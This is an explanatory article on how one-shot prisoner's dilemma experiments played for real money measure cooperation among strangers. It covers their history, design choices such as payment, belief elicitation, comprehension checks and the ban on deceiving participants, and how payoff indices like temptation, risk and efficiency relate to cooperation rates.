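# The one-shot prisoner's dilemma played for money as a measure of cooperation among strangers

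## What is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and why use one to measure cooperation?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and it has since become a standard tool for studying cooperation in economics, psychology and political science. In the one-shot version, two people play a single round and don't meet again, so they can't reward or punish each other later. Researchers often measure how cooperative people are towards strangers by having them play this version for a small sum of real money and recording the share who cooperate, known as the cooperation rate.

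### The game in dollars

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran such an experiment in a classroom at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each participant chose between two options, A and B, and earned an amount that depended on that choice and on the choice of an anonymous partner somewhere in the same room. Option A was cooperating and option B was defecting. In one version of the game the payoffs were these:

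| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $5 each | player $1, partner $7 |
| **Player defects** | player $7, partner $1 | $2 each |

If the partner cooperates, the player earns $5 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns $1 by cooperating and $2 by defecting. Defection pays more in both cases, so a player who wants only money will defect whatever the partner is expected to do. Game theorists call such an option a dominant strategy. The partner faces the same payoffs, and if both players defect, each earns $2 instead of the $5 they would each have earned by cooperating.

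A player earns more by defecting even if they trust their partner to cooperate. If the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating earns 1 + 4*q* dollars on average and defecting earns 2 + 5*q*. Cooperating therefore costs the player 1 + *q* dollars, which ranges from $1 to $2 and is highest when the partner is sure to cooperate. But it raises the partner's earnings by $4 or $5. Of the 83 people who played this version, 51% cooperated.

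Researchers label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators each get R (the reward), and two defectors each get P (the punishment). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Because T > R and P > S, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But because R > P, both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

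Many researchers add the condition 2R > T + S, which Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, credit to a 1965 book by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah. It rules out games in which a pair earns most when one player cooperates and the other defects. The game above meets the condition, since two cooperators share $10 and a mismatched pair shares $8. But Charness and colleagues also ran a version that paid each player only $3 for mutual cooperation, so two cooperators shared $6 while a mismatched pair still shared $8. In that version, a player who cared only about the pair's total would want to defect on a cooperator, which makes a low cooperation rate hard to interpret as selfishness. Not all published experiments meet the condition, so it is worth checking before comparing their results.

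### Money and utility

The table shows how much money each player receives, not how much each player values the outcome. In game theory, the numbers in a matrix normally stand for utility, which ranks outcomes by everything the player cares about. If the dollar amounts were utilities, cooperating would be a mistake. But experimenters can only hand out money, and Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) stress in *Economic Games*, a guide to such experiments, that game theory does not specify how money translates into preferences. Someone who would rather see both players get $5 than take $7 and leave a stranger with $1 acts rationally by cooperating.

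A player who cares enough about her partner's earnings will prefer to cooperate. Suppose she values each dollar her partner gets at *w* dollars of her own, an idea that Charness and colleagues trace to the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5*w* to her and defecting is worth 7 + *w*, so she prefers to cooperate when *w* is above one half. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 7*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*, so she prefers to cooperate when *w* is above one fifth. A player who values a stranger's dollar at sixty cents will therefore cooperate whatever she expects her partner to do, so she faces no dilemma.

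So the usual prediction that nobody will cooperate assumes that players are selfish and that utility equals money. The experiment is supposed to measure how far people's behavior departs from that prediction. Thielmann and colleagues caution that players may also depart from it by choosing carelessly or misunderstanding the game.

### What the design takes away

People have many reasons to cooperate besides goodwill. A shopkeeper gives honest change partly because customers come back and talk to their neighbours. Each feature of the one-shot game is meant to remove one such reason.

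Playing a single round removes the chance to reciprocate later. When the same two people will meet again, cooperating now may encourage the other to cooperate later, so even a selfish player can find it worthwhile. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared the two situations at the University of Iowa. Participants who kept the same partner for ten rounds cooperated in 52% to 57% of their choices, compared with 22% in the last ten of twenty games for those who met a new partner every time. Calculation may not explain the whole gap, because only 3 of the 30 pairs in the longer games behaved as the leading theory of reputation-building predicts. Still, the higher figure probably reflects a good deal besides kindness towards strangers.

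Anonymity keeps players from gaining or losing a reputation. This is easy to arrange when everyone makes one choice and leaves. It is harder when the same people play a series of games with changing partners, because the victim of a defection may defect on somebody else, and so on until someone defects on the first defector. Cooper and colleagues prevented this by splitting 40 participants into two groups and pairing them across the groups in an order that kept a player's choices from affecting any future partner. Even so, cooperation fell from 38% in the first ten games to 22% in the last ten.

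That fall matters because researchers use "one-shot" in two ways. Some, like Cooper and colleagues, use it for a series of single encounters, and others use it for a single decision. Charness and colleagues had each person make only one decision, and as far as they knew, theirs was the only laboratory study to have done so. Cooperation rates from the two kinds of experiment are not interchangeable, because people in a series can learn and change their minds about their partners.

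When a prisoner's dilemma is played for real money, a player who cooperates gives some of it up. Researchers call a game with real payment incentivised. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) recounts that the argument for real payment is older than the prisoner's dilemma. In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a study in which people chose between imaginary bundles of hats, coats and shoes. The economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that such answers were valueless "because the subject cannot know how he would react." Hypothetical questions about cooperation have a further problem, because people like to appear generous. Anyone can describe themselves as considerate on a questionnaire for free, but appearing considerate in the Santa Barbara game cost a dollar or two.

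A one-shot game played for money rules out later meetings, reputation and the chance to flatter oneself for free as reasons to cooperate, so researchers commonly infer that a person who still cooperates has some disposition to treat strangers well. The inference is reasonable, but the design does not fully establish it. According to Thielmann and colleagues, when both players in a one-shot game choose at the same time, their choices can reflect both concern for the other person's welfare and beliefs about what the other person will do. Someone may defect out of greed, or because she expects her partner to defect and does not want to be the one left with $1, and the experimenter records the same choice in both cases.

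### How the one-shot game came into use

Flood and Dresher's own experiment had almost none of this. In January 1950 they had the same two people play the game a hundred times for pennies. If both had always defected, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They finished with 40 and 65 cents, well above the earnings from constant defection and well short of those from full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

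John Nash did not accept this as a test of the equilibrium named after him. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amounted to "one large multimove game", in which each could respond to what the other had done before. He suggested rotating the players and telling them nothing about the others' choices until the end, which is close to what experimenters later did. Flood (1958) printed the objection in *Some Experimental Games* but kept his original interpretation. Nash was right, at least about the method, because cooperation over a hundred rounds is poor evidence of what the same people would do in one.

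The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners later, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor separately tempts two suspects to confess. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, follows the usual account in crediting Tucker with the name as well. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the name was not in Tucker's original handout and first appeared in print in a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

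For a long time, most experimenters continued to study repeated play. In part of their 1965 work, Rapoport and Chammah had seventy pairs play 300 rounds each, with ten pairs assigned to each of seven payoff matrices. One-shot games became common later, as researchers became interested in cooperation that the prospect of future gain could not explain.

By then researchers had several games related to the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say, so beliefs about the other person's choice play no part. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back, which separates trusting from being trustworthy. In the public goods game, members of a group put as much money as they like into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total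 and shares it equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. With suitable payoffs, a prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game for two people who must give everything or nothing. The games overlap, but Thielmann and colleagues cite several studies in which people's behaviour in one game was far from a perfect predictor of their behaviour in another.

### Comparing groups, ranking people and predicting behaviour

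Researchers put the cooperation rate to different uses, and evidence that supports one of them may do little for another.

The least demanding use of the game is to compare groups or treatments. An experimenter might change the payoffs or the instructions for half the participants and see whether more of them cooperate. The experimenter needs to assign participants at random, so that the two halves do not differ in other ways, and needs enough of them. If half of a group of 100 cooperate, the standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary by chance, is five percentage points. Individual choices can be quite erratic and the comparison still works, because random variation averages out across the group.

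One round of the game is less useful for ranking individuals, because a single choice sorts people into only two classes and cannot separate a wholehearted cooperator from someone who nearly defected. Ranking people also requires that they tend to make the same choice again. Suppose half the people in one population always cooperate and half never do, while everyone in another population decides by tossing a coin. Both populations have a cooperation rate of about 50%, today and next month, so one round cannot distinguish them. A single choice shows how a person will always play in the first population, but it doesn't help predict a person's next choice in the second.

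To find out which population is closer to the truth, researchers need to know the measure's test–retest reliability, which is how closely people's scores agree when the measure is repeated later. The data from Cooper and colleagues give an early hint, although they came from a single session. Over the last ten games, 14 of their 40 participants defected every time, one cooperated every time, and the other 25 did some of each. Some of that switching may reflect changing beliefs about partners rather than noise. But for most of those 25 people, the label "cooperator" or "defector" would have depended on which game the researcher picked.

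A researcher may also want to know whether people who cooperate for $5 share information with colleagues or help a stranger in the street. This is a question of external validity, meaning how far an experimental result holds outside the experiment, and answering it requires records of the outside behaviour. On the standard assumptions of test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so if two rounds of the game correlate at 0.25, one round cannot correlate with any outside behaviour at more than 0.5. Even a highly reliable measure may fail to predict outside behaviour. For example, a person might defect every time because she regards laboratory games as puzzles about money, but be generous everywhere else.

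External validity also applies to comparisons between groups. A rule change that raises cooperation in the game might or might not raise it in an office, regardless of whether the game can identify the most cooperative person there.

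## How is such an experiment run?

The classroom experiment in Santa Barbara needed little equipment. Charness and colleagues held twelve sessions of 22 to 34 people, 348 in all, and nobody took part twice. Participants sat far enough apart to answer in private. The experimenters drew the payoff table on the board, then handed out the instructions and read them aloud. They explained each possible outcome and took questions. The instructions called the partner "the other person" and never mentioned cooperating or defecting.

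Each participant then made a choice, and the experimenters paired people at random by ID number. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, which included a surprise question about what percentage of people had cooperated. Participants who guessed within five percentage points of the true figure earned $3. The session took about 40 minutes, and participants earned about $11 on average, including $4 for arriving on time.

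A forty-minute session yields only one choice per person. Researchers have found cheaper ways to run the game and ways to get more data from each participant, but most of these affect either the choice itself or the mix of people who make it.

### Running the game online

Gächter and colleagues recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and ran the experiment in web browsers. Software paired participants while they were online. Each pair played eight versions of the game with different payoffs, and before every choice each player had to correctly answer eight questions about what the two players would earn. Nobody learned what their partner had done until the end, when the software picked one of the eight games at random and paid both players for it. The session took about half an hour, and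 students earned £4.79 on average and workers $5.00.

The options again had neutral names, but the software varied which one was called A. This precaution mattered because, in a second study of 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers who played one game each, most seem to have expected their partner to pick whichever option was labelled A, regardless of the payoffs. At Santa Barbara, A was always the cooperative option, which would have raised cooperation rates there somewhat if people also lean towards A in their own choices. The increase would probably have been similar in all four versions of the game, so the comparisons between versions would still hold.

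People drop out of online experiments more often than classroom ones. When someone in the first Nottingham study stopped typing or moving the mouse for 30 seconds, a voice alert sounded and text blinked on the screen. After another 30 seconds of inactivity, the software removed them. Even so, 39 of the 160 workers (24%) dropped out, compared with 3 of the 162 students (2%). The experimenters still had to pay the partners left behind, so the computer gave each of them one of the four outcomes of a randomly drawn game. The instructions explained this rule, so players knew that their choices might not count.

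When each player chooses only once and without seeing the other's choice, researchers can collect the choices with ordinary survey software and pair the players afterwards. Participants then don't have to wait for a partner, and one person dropping out doesn't affect anyone else. However, they have to wait to learn what they earned, and they may find it harder to believe that the partner is real because no partner is present while they choose.

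Live pairing is essential when players respond to each other over several rounds. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) tested it with Mechanical Turk workers, who played a public goods game in groups of four for twenty rounds. Of the workers who passed the comprehension questions, 11% never got into a group because too few others were waiting, and 18% of those who started playing dropped out. A single dropout spoils the data for a whole group, and only 53% of groups finished with all four members. A complete group still cost less than in the laboratory, about $47 compared with $80.

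Dropouts mainly add expense if people leave for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a bad connection, but they bias the results if, for example, cooperators leave in disgust after meeting defectors. Arechar and colleagues found no sign of such bias, since neither workers' contributions nor their earnings predicted who left. That result may not hold for other designs, so researchers who compare treatments need to check their own dropouts, because a slow or confusing treatment could drive away people who would have stayed in a quick one.

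### How many games to play, and which to pay for

An experiment needs far fewer participants if each person plays several games. Gächter and colleagues compared eight payoff tables with about 320 people when everyone played all eight games, and needed about 1,600 when each person played one. But Mechanical Turk workers cooperated in 49% of their choices when they played all eight, and in about 55% when they played one. When people played all eight, cooperation also tended to fall from game to game, although they had learned nothing about their partners. A larger gain from defecting on a cooperator reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games, perhaps because seeing the payoffs change drew attention to them.

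Gächter and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which players learned the result of each game before starting the next, and in all three these results affected later choices. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the results until the end, which has almost no drawback unless they want to study learning.

An experimenter who runs several games must also decide whether to pay for all of them or for one chosen at random. Paying for one allows larger stakes in each game on the same budget, but makes each choice less likely to count. In some of the Nottingham games, a player whose partner cooperated could gain an extra $3 by defecting. Each game had a one-in-eight chance of being paid, so the expected extra gain was about 38 cents. In the second study, the same game was certain to be paid, and the extra gain was $1.20 despite a lower exchange rate. The two studies therefore differed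 in their stakes as well as in the number of games, and either difference could have contributed to the gap between 49% and 55%.

Charness and colleagues paid for every choice because they were not convinced that random payment produces the same behaviour. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) are less worried. In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, they cite a survey of lottery experiments that found no significant effect from diluting the stakes this way. However, a choice between lotteries affects nobody else, so the finding may not apply to a game in which people weigh their own earnings against a stranger's.

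### Graded and conditional choices

Players in the standard game choose between two options, but in a continuous version they decide how much to give. In *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation*, Deng, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) gave each of 90 students in Tokyo 150 yen (about $1.30) and asked how much they wanted to pass to their partner, who would receive double that amount. Two players who gave everything would get 300 yen each, and two who gave nothing would keep 150 each. A player who gave nothing to a partner who gave everything would get 450 yen and leave the partner with none. Giving everything therefore costs a player 150 yen whatever the partner does, whereas in the Santa Barbara game the cost of cooperating depends on the partner's choice.

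The students gave 57% of their money on average, but this doesn't mean that 57% of them cooperated. The average would be the same if 57% of them gave everything and the rest gave nothing, or if everyone gave about 85 yen. The standard deviation would be about 50 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. It was 34, so the students gave different amounts, and some gave only part of their money.

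The format can also change how much people cooperate. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) had 97 students in Potsdam each play ten anonymous partners simultaneously. Some had to treat all ten alike, and 75% of them cooperated. The others could choose how many partners to cooperate with, and chose six on average. Heuer and Orland had predicted the opposite, thinking an all-or-nothing choice would frighten well-meaning people into defecting. Instead, it seems to have led many people who would have cooperated with some partners to cooperate with all of them. The graded choices also followed players' expectations more closely, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.14 for the all-or-nothing choices. A graded choice probably reveals more about each person, but its average isn't directly comparable with a cooperation rate from the standard game.

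In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other responds. Blanco and colleagues used a version in which both players got 10 units of experimental money if the first mover defected. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover could either cooperate, so that both got 14, or defect, taking 17 and leaving the first mover with 7. A second mover who takes the 17 already knows that her partner cooperated, so she can't be defecting out of fear that her partner will defect. The first mover's choice is harder to interpret. Even a selfish first mover who doesn't mind risk will cooperate if she thinks the chance of a cooperative response is above 3 in 7, because she then expects to earn more than 10.

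In the strategy method, second movers state in advance how they would respond to each possible move, and the experimenter carries out the response that matches the first mover's actual choice. This records how each second mover would treat both a cooperator and a defector, whereas waiting for the first move would reveal only one of these responses. Someone who would cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector is a conditional cooperator, and someone who would defect on both is a free rider.

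Blanco and colleagues had 60 students choose as both first and second mover before a random draw assigned the roles. As second mover, 32 of them chose to cooperate if the first mover cooperated. The researchers did not ask how the students would respond to defection, because 96% and 94% of second movers in two earlier experiments had responded by defecting. This made the session simpler, but it did not separate conditional cooperators from the few people who would cooperate regardless.

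People may respond to a real move differently from how they said they would in advance. Charness and colleagues cite evidence that the strategy method, which collects these advance responses, preserves differences between treatments but not the overall level of cooperation. It is therefore safer for comparing treatments than for estimating how many people cooperate.

### Asking players what they expect

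Many researchers ask players what they expect others to do, to separate greed from mistrust as reasons for defecting. But asking before players choose can affect their choice. Heuer and Orland report that in Rachel Croson's experiment, people cooperated about 30% less when they first had to predict what their partner would do. According to Blanco and colleagues, however, a later experiment failed to replicate Croson's results, and several others found that asking about beliefs made no significant difference.

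Asking afterwards avoids this problem, but people may then adjust their answers to fit what they have just done. In the version of the Santa Barbara game that paid $5 for mutual cooperation, cooperators guessed on average that 65% of people had cooperated, and defectors guessed 30%. Charness and colleagues therefore also asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates. They too expected more cooperation when it paid better, so self-justification cannot fully explain the players' guesses.

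Paying for accurate guesses encourages people to think, but it also allows them to hedge. Suppose a first mover in the game run by Blanco and colleagues cooperates and believes that six of the nine other people would respond by cooperating. A perfect guess pays 15 units, and the payment falls with the square of the error. If only two of the nine would cooperate, she will probably get 7 units from the game. Her honest guess of six then pays 12.0 units, but a guess of four would have paid 14.3. If eight would cooperate, she will probably get 14 units from the game, and the honest guess pays 14.3 while the lower one pays 12.0. Understating her belief therefore earns her more when few would cooperate and less when many would. A cautious player might cooperate only because she can hedge in this way, in which case both her guess and her choice would mislead the researcher.

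Blanco and colleagues removed the chance to hedge by paying for either the game or the guess, chosen at random. They tried this rule on 30 students and the usual rule, which pays for both, on another 30. First movers cooperated about equally often under the two rules (17 and 16 of them), and those who cooperated made almost identical guesses (averages of 6.2 and 6.1), so there was no sign of hedging. They qualified this conclusion in the version they later published, where they found that many people did hedge when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong, and that some players responded to the hedging they expected from others.

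Gächter and colleagues avoided the problem by not paying for guesses, and they cite a study that found unpaid guesses just as accurate. Charness and colleagues did pay, but they asked for guesses without warning after the players had chosen, so the question could not have affected anyone's choice. This order seems better when the cooperation rate is the main result, because any distortion is confined to the guesses.

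### Checking that players understand

A player who misreads the payoff table may cooperate by mistake, and her choice looks the same as a kind one. Participants in a classroom can ask for help, but online experimenters usually set comprehension questions instead and must decide what to do with people who get them wrong. In their second study, Gächter and colleagues removed participants who failed three times. In the public goods experiment by Arechar and colleagues, 83% of the people who reached the questions passed. Others had dropped out before that point.

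Removing people who fail questions about the payoff table makes the remaining choices easier to interpret, but the sample no longer represents everyone who signed up. Suppose 83% pass and half of those cooperate. If the others had stayed, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 42%, if none of them cooperated, to 58%, if all of them did. Those extremes are unlikely, but people who fail may well behave differently from those who pass. People who are good at that sort of task are more likely to pass, and at Santa Barbara, students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, cooperated somewhat more than others with the same expectations about their partners.

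Explaining the mistake and letting people try again loses fewer participants than excluding everyone who fails the comprehension questions. A researcher can also let everyone play, record who failed, and report the cooperation rate with and without them. Exclusions are most dangerous when a study compares treatments. If the questions are harder in one treatment, the people who remain in it will differ from those who remain in the other, even though the researcher assigned everyone at random.

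### Telling the truth about the partner

Economists generally forbid lying to participants, including about whether their partner exists. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) describes the rule as a way to protect a public good, participants' trust in what experimenters tell them. A researcher who lies may get a more convenient experiment, but other researchers then have to work with participants who have become suspicious. Sociologists and social psychologists typically allow deception. According to *Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012), the dispute is less about ethics than about whether deception makes results invalid.

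The rule against deception clearly forbids lies but is vague about omissions. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2022), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, surveyed 788 experimental economists and found that they disagreed widely about practices that omit something or mislead without an outright lie. The surprise question at Santa Barbara was such an omission. Deng and colleagues went further by telling their students that the partner was an experimenter whom they would never meet. In fact, no experimenter played, and the payoffs depended on what another student gave. Most economists would not allow this. It also affects how to interpret the 57%, because the students thought they were giving money to a member of the research team, not to another student.

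Doubting that the partner is a real person weakens the reason to cooperate. In the $5 version of the Santa Barbara game, a player who values a stranger's dollar at sixty cents will cooperate whatever she expects her partner to do. If she thinks there is an even chance that her partner is a computer program, she values the partner's dollar at only thirty cents. She will now defect if she expects her partner to cooperate, because cooperating in that case requires a value of at least fifty cents. The experimenter would record a selfish choice even though she is as generous as before.

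Participants may doubt that their partner is real, particularly online, where researchers from every discipline recruit from the same pool. An economist who never lies to participants may still recruit people whom a psychologist recently deceived. Arechar and colleagues stated in their task description that groups consisted of real people, and they tried to maintain a good reputation among workers. In a classroom, participants can see the people who might be their partner.

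### What to report

A reader can interpret a cooperation rate only if the report states:

- all four payoffs in real money, along with any fee for taking part;
- where the participants came from, and how many of them failed the comprehension questions, dropped out or never got a partner;
- how many games each person played, and whether they saw any results in between;
- the chance that a given choice would count for payment;
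- what participants knew about their partner, and whether it was true;
- whether the choice was all-or-nothing, graded or conditional on the partner's move;
- when the researchers asked about expectations, if they did, and whether they paid for accuracy;
- the full instructions, including the names of the options.

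## Which payoffs make people cooperate more?

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma strongly affect how often people cooperate. They would have no effect if people cared only about their own money, because defecting always earns more. At Santa Barbara, Charness and colleagues varied only R, the reward for mutual cooperation. When R was $3, 23% of participants cooperated. The rate rose to 34% at $4, 51% at $5 and 60% at $6, an average of about 12 percentage points per dollar.

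A higher R may increase cooperation for at least two reasons. It makes mutual cooperation more valuable compared with mutual defection, and it shrinks the gain from defecting on a cooperator. To separate these incentives, researchers summarise each payoff table with one or more indices.

### Four indices

The best known is the K-index, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

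The range from T to S consists of three gaps. T − R is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, and P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. K is R − P divided by the whole range, T − S, so it lies between 0 and 1. People should cooperate more when K is higher. Adding a dollar to either of the other two gaps lowers K by the same amount.

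Two games can therefore have the same K and quite different incentives. The economist Friederike Mengel used three separate indices instead:

- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator;
- RISK = (P − S)/P, the proportion of P that a player loses by cooperating with a defector;
- EFF = (R − P)/R, the efficiency gain from mutual cooperation.

In the Santa Barbara games, T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, which gives these values:

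| R | K-index | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | 2R (T + S = $8) | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | $6 | 23% |
| $4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $8 | 34% |
| $5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 | $10 | 51% |
| $6 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.67 | $12 | 60% |

RISK stays the same throughout, but EFF rises as TEMPT falls, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed people's choices. Only the $5 and $6 games meet the condition 2R > T + S. The two sides are equal at $4, and the condition fails at $3. Cooperation rates in the $5 and $6 games differ by nine or ten percentage points, with a standard error of about eight. The overall trend is clear, but these two games alone would be weak evidence for it.

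Charness and colleagues attributed the trend to the pair's combined earnings from cooperating. *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) tested this explanation with the same values of T, P and S. When both players got the same reward for mutual cooperation, people again cooperated more at $6 than at $4, and more at $4 than at $3. In another version, mutual cooperation paid one player $4 and the other $6. The players who would get $4 cooperated less than when both would get $4, even though the pair's total was higher. The players who would get $6 cooperated 36% of the time, compared with 35% when both would get $4. A larger reward for one player therefore did little to increase that player's cooperation unless the partner got it too. None of the four indices reflects this when calculated from one player's payoffs.

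The indices also differ in how they treat money that everyone receives regardless of the game. Participants got $4 for arriving on time. Adding this to every payoff in the $5 game leaves K at 0.50 but lowers RISK from 0.50 to 0.17 and EFF from 0.60 to 0.33. Researchers who use Mengel's indices need to decide whether to count such fees. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes none of the four indices.

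### Mengel's comparison of earlier experiments

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel 2018) combined data from 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The data included 73 games that were either played once or played with changing partners. Across those games, RISK best explained the differences in cooperation rates. After allowing for the other two indices, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower when RISK was 0.1 higher. It was 2.9 points higher when EFF was 0.1 higher, and TEMPT made practically no difference.

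In a blog post for LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that people often fail to cooperate because they fear exploitation, not because they are greedy. Her example of a low-risk game was the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one contestant steals, the other gets nothing either way, and so loses no money by choosing to split. Contestants cooperate surprisingly often.

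However, *Golden Balls* is not a prisoner's dilemma by the strict definition. P equals S, so defecting earns no more than cooperating when the other player defects, and 2R equals T + S because the total payout is the same whether one or both contestants cooperate. Some games in Mengel's data had similar features, so Gächter and colleagues tested how much those games affected the result. They first removed seven games that did not satisfy T > R > P > S, and the estimated effect of a 0.1 rise in RISK fell from 2.6 points to 1.4. When they also required 2R > T + S, 36 games remained and the estimate fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

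This weakens the case for RISK but does not refute it. With only 36 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.0 points to a rise of about 2.1, which includes Mengel's original estimate. The experiments also differed in their instructions and other procedures, which could have varied along with the payoffs. A better test would change one index at a time within a single experiment.

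### Changing one index at a time

Gächter and colleagues began with a preliminary experiment in which 62 Nottingham students played 15 games that met both conditions. Cooperation rates ranged from 37% to 77% and rose strongly with EFF. In two of the games, T was £9.80, R was £5 and S was zero. 37% of students cooperated in the game that gave two defectors £4.80 each, compared with 76% in the game that gave them 20p each.

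Lowering P in this way also reduced the loss from cooperating with a defector, from £4.80 to 20p, although RISK stayed at 1, as it does whenever S is zero. Another pair of games suggests that this smaller loss does not explain the extra cooperation. In those games T was £12, R was £8.40 and P was £4.80, and lowering S from £4.60 to zero increased the loss from 20p to £4.80. Cooperation was 53% with the smaller loss and 60% with the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

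For their main experiments, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games, one for each combination of low and high values of the three indices. They kept R at 500 tokens. T affects only TEMPT and S only RISK, so each could be changed alone. P affects both EFF and RISK, so when they doubled P from 200 to 400, they also doubled S to keep RISK constant. TEMPT was 0.17 or 0.38, RISK was 0.55 or 0.90, and EFF was 0.20 or 0.60.

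Students and online workers played all eight games in the first study, and about 1,600 workers played one game each in the second. The percentages who cooperated were:

| T | R | P | S | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
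| 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Averaging the four games with a low value of an index, and comparing them with the four that have a high value, gives the following changes in percentage points:

| Change | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
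|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TEMPT | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Higher RISK | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Higher EFF | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Gächter and colleagues reached the same conclusions with regressions that controlled for age, sex and other characteristics. EFF increased cooperation in both studies, TEMPT reduced it only when people played all eight games, and RISK had no significant effect in either study. People who played all eight games cooperated about ten points less when TEMPT was high. The one-game study was large enough to make an effect that large unlikely, because its 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about five points.

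In the one-game study, however, the effect of EFF depended on T. When T was 600, cooperation rates were 14 points higher in the games with higher EFF, at both values of RISK. When T was 800, they were three points higher at one value of RISK and no higher at the other. The gap between the effects at the two values of T is about 12 points, with a standard error of about five. The workers who played all eight games showed much the same pattern, with increases of 9 and 12 points at the lower T, and a two-point rise and a two-point fall at the higher one. This pattern was noticed only after the results were seen, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that a larger gain from mutual cooperation may do little when defecting on a cooperator is very profitable. Temptation may therefore matter in single games too, even though its average effect there was close to zero.

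People's expectations may explain why RISK did not matter. Gächter and colleagues point out that the loss from cooperating with a defector is relevant only to people who think their partner is likely to defect, and most of them want to defect anyway.

### Why temptation mattered only across several games

Gächter and colleagues suggest that people need a contrast to notice temptation, and someone who sees only one table has no other value of T to compare the 800 with. People may need less contrast to notice the gain from mutual cooperation, because many dislike unequal outcomes and so look first at the two outcomes that pay both players the same. This account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, and a player who sees only one table can still compare T with R.

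Another possibility is that people who play several games notice that only the payoffs differ between screens and assume the experimenter wants them to respond to the changes. But that would also give them a reason to respond to RISK, and they did not.

The option labels provide some evidence that people who played once paid less attention to the payoffs. In the one-game study, workers cooperated 31 points less when the cooperative option was labeled B than when it was labeled A, a larger effect than that of any payoff change in the study. In the eight-game study, the labels made almost no difference for students or workers. Perhaps practice taught people to read the table instead of choosing A by default. Inattention cannot fully explain the missing effect of TEMPT, however, because EFF had a clear effect in the one-game study too.

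After the one-game study, Gächter and colleagues recommended increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation, whereas Mengel had recommended reducing the risk of cooperating. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had called curbing temptation the most important way to improve cooperation. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) still reported that temptation reduced cooperation in both of its experiments, but each participant had played a series of games. When applying this research to a real situation, it therefore matters whether people there face one decision in isolation or can compare it with others.

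### When some payoffs are losses

None of the payoffs in the Santa Barbara and Nottingham games were negative. In *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025) studied games in which some payoffs are. They distinguished two ways people might dislike losses. Under loss aversion, each dollar lost counts for more than a dollar gained, so the extra penalty grows in proportion to the loss. Under loss avoidance, any loss, however small, carries the same extra penalty.

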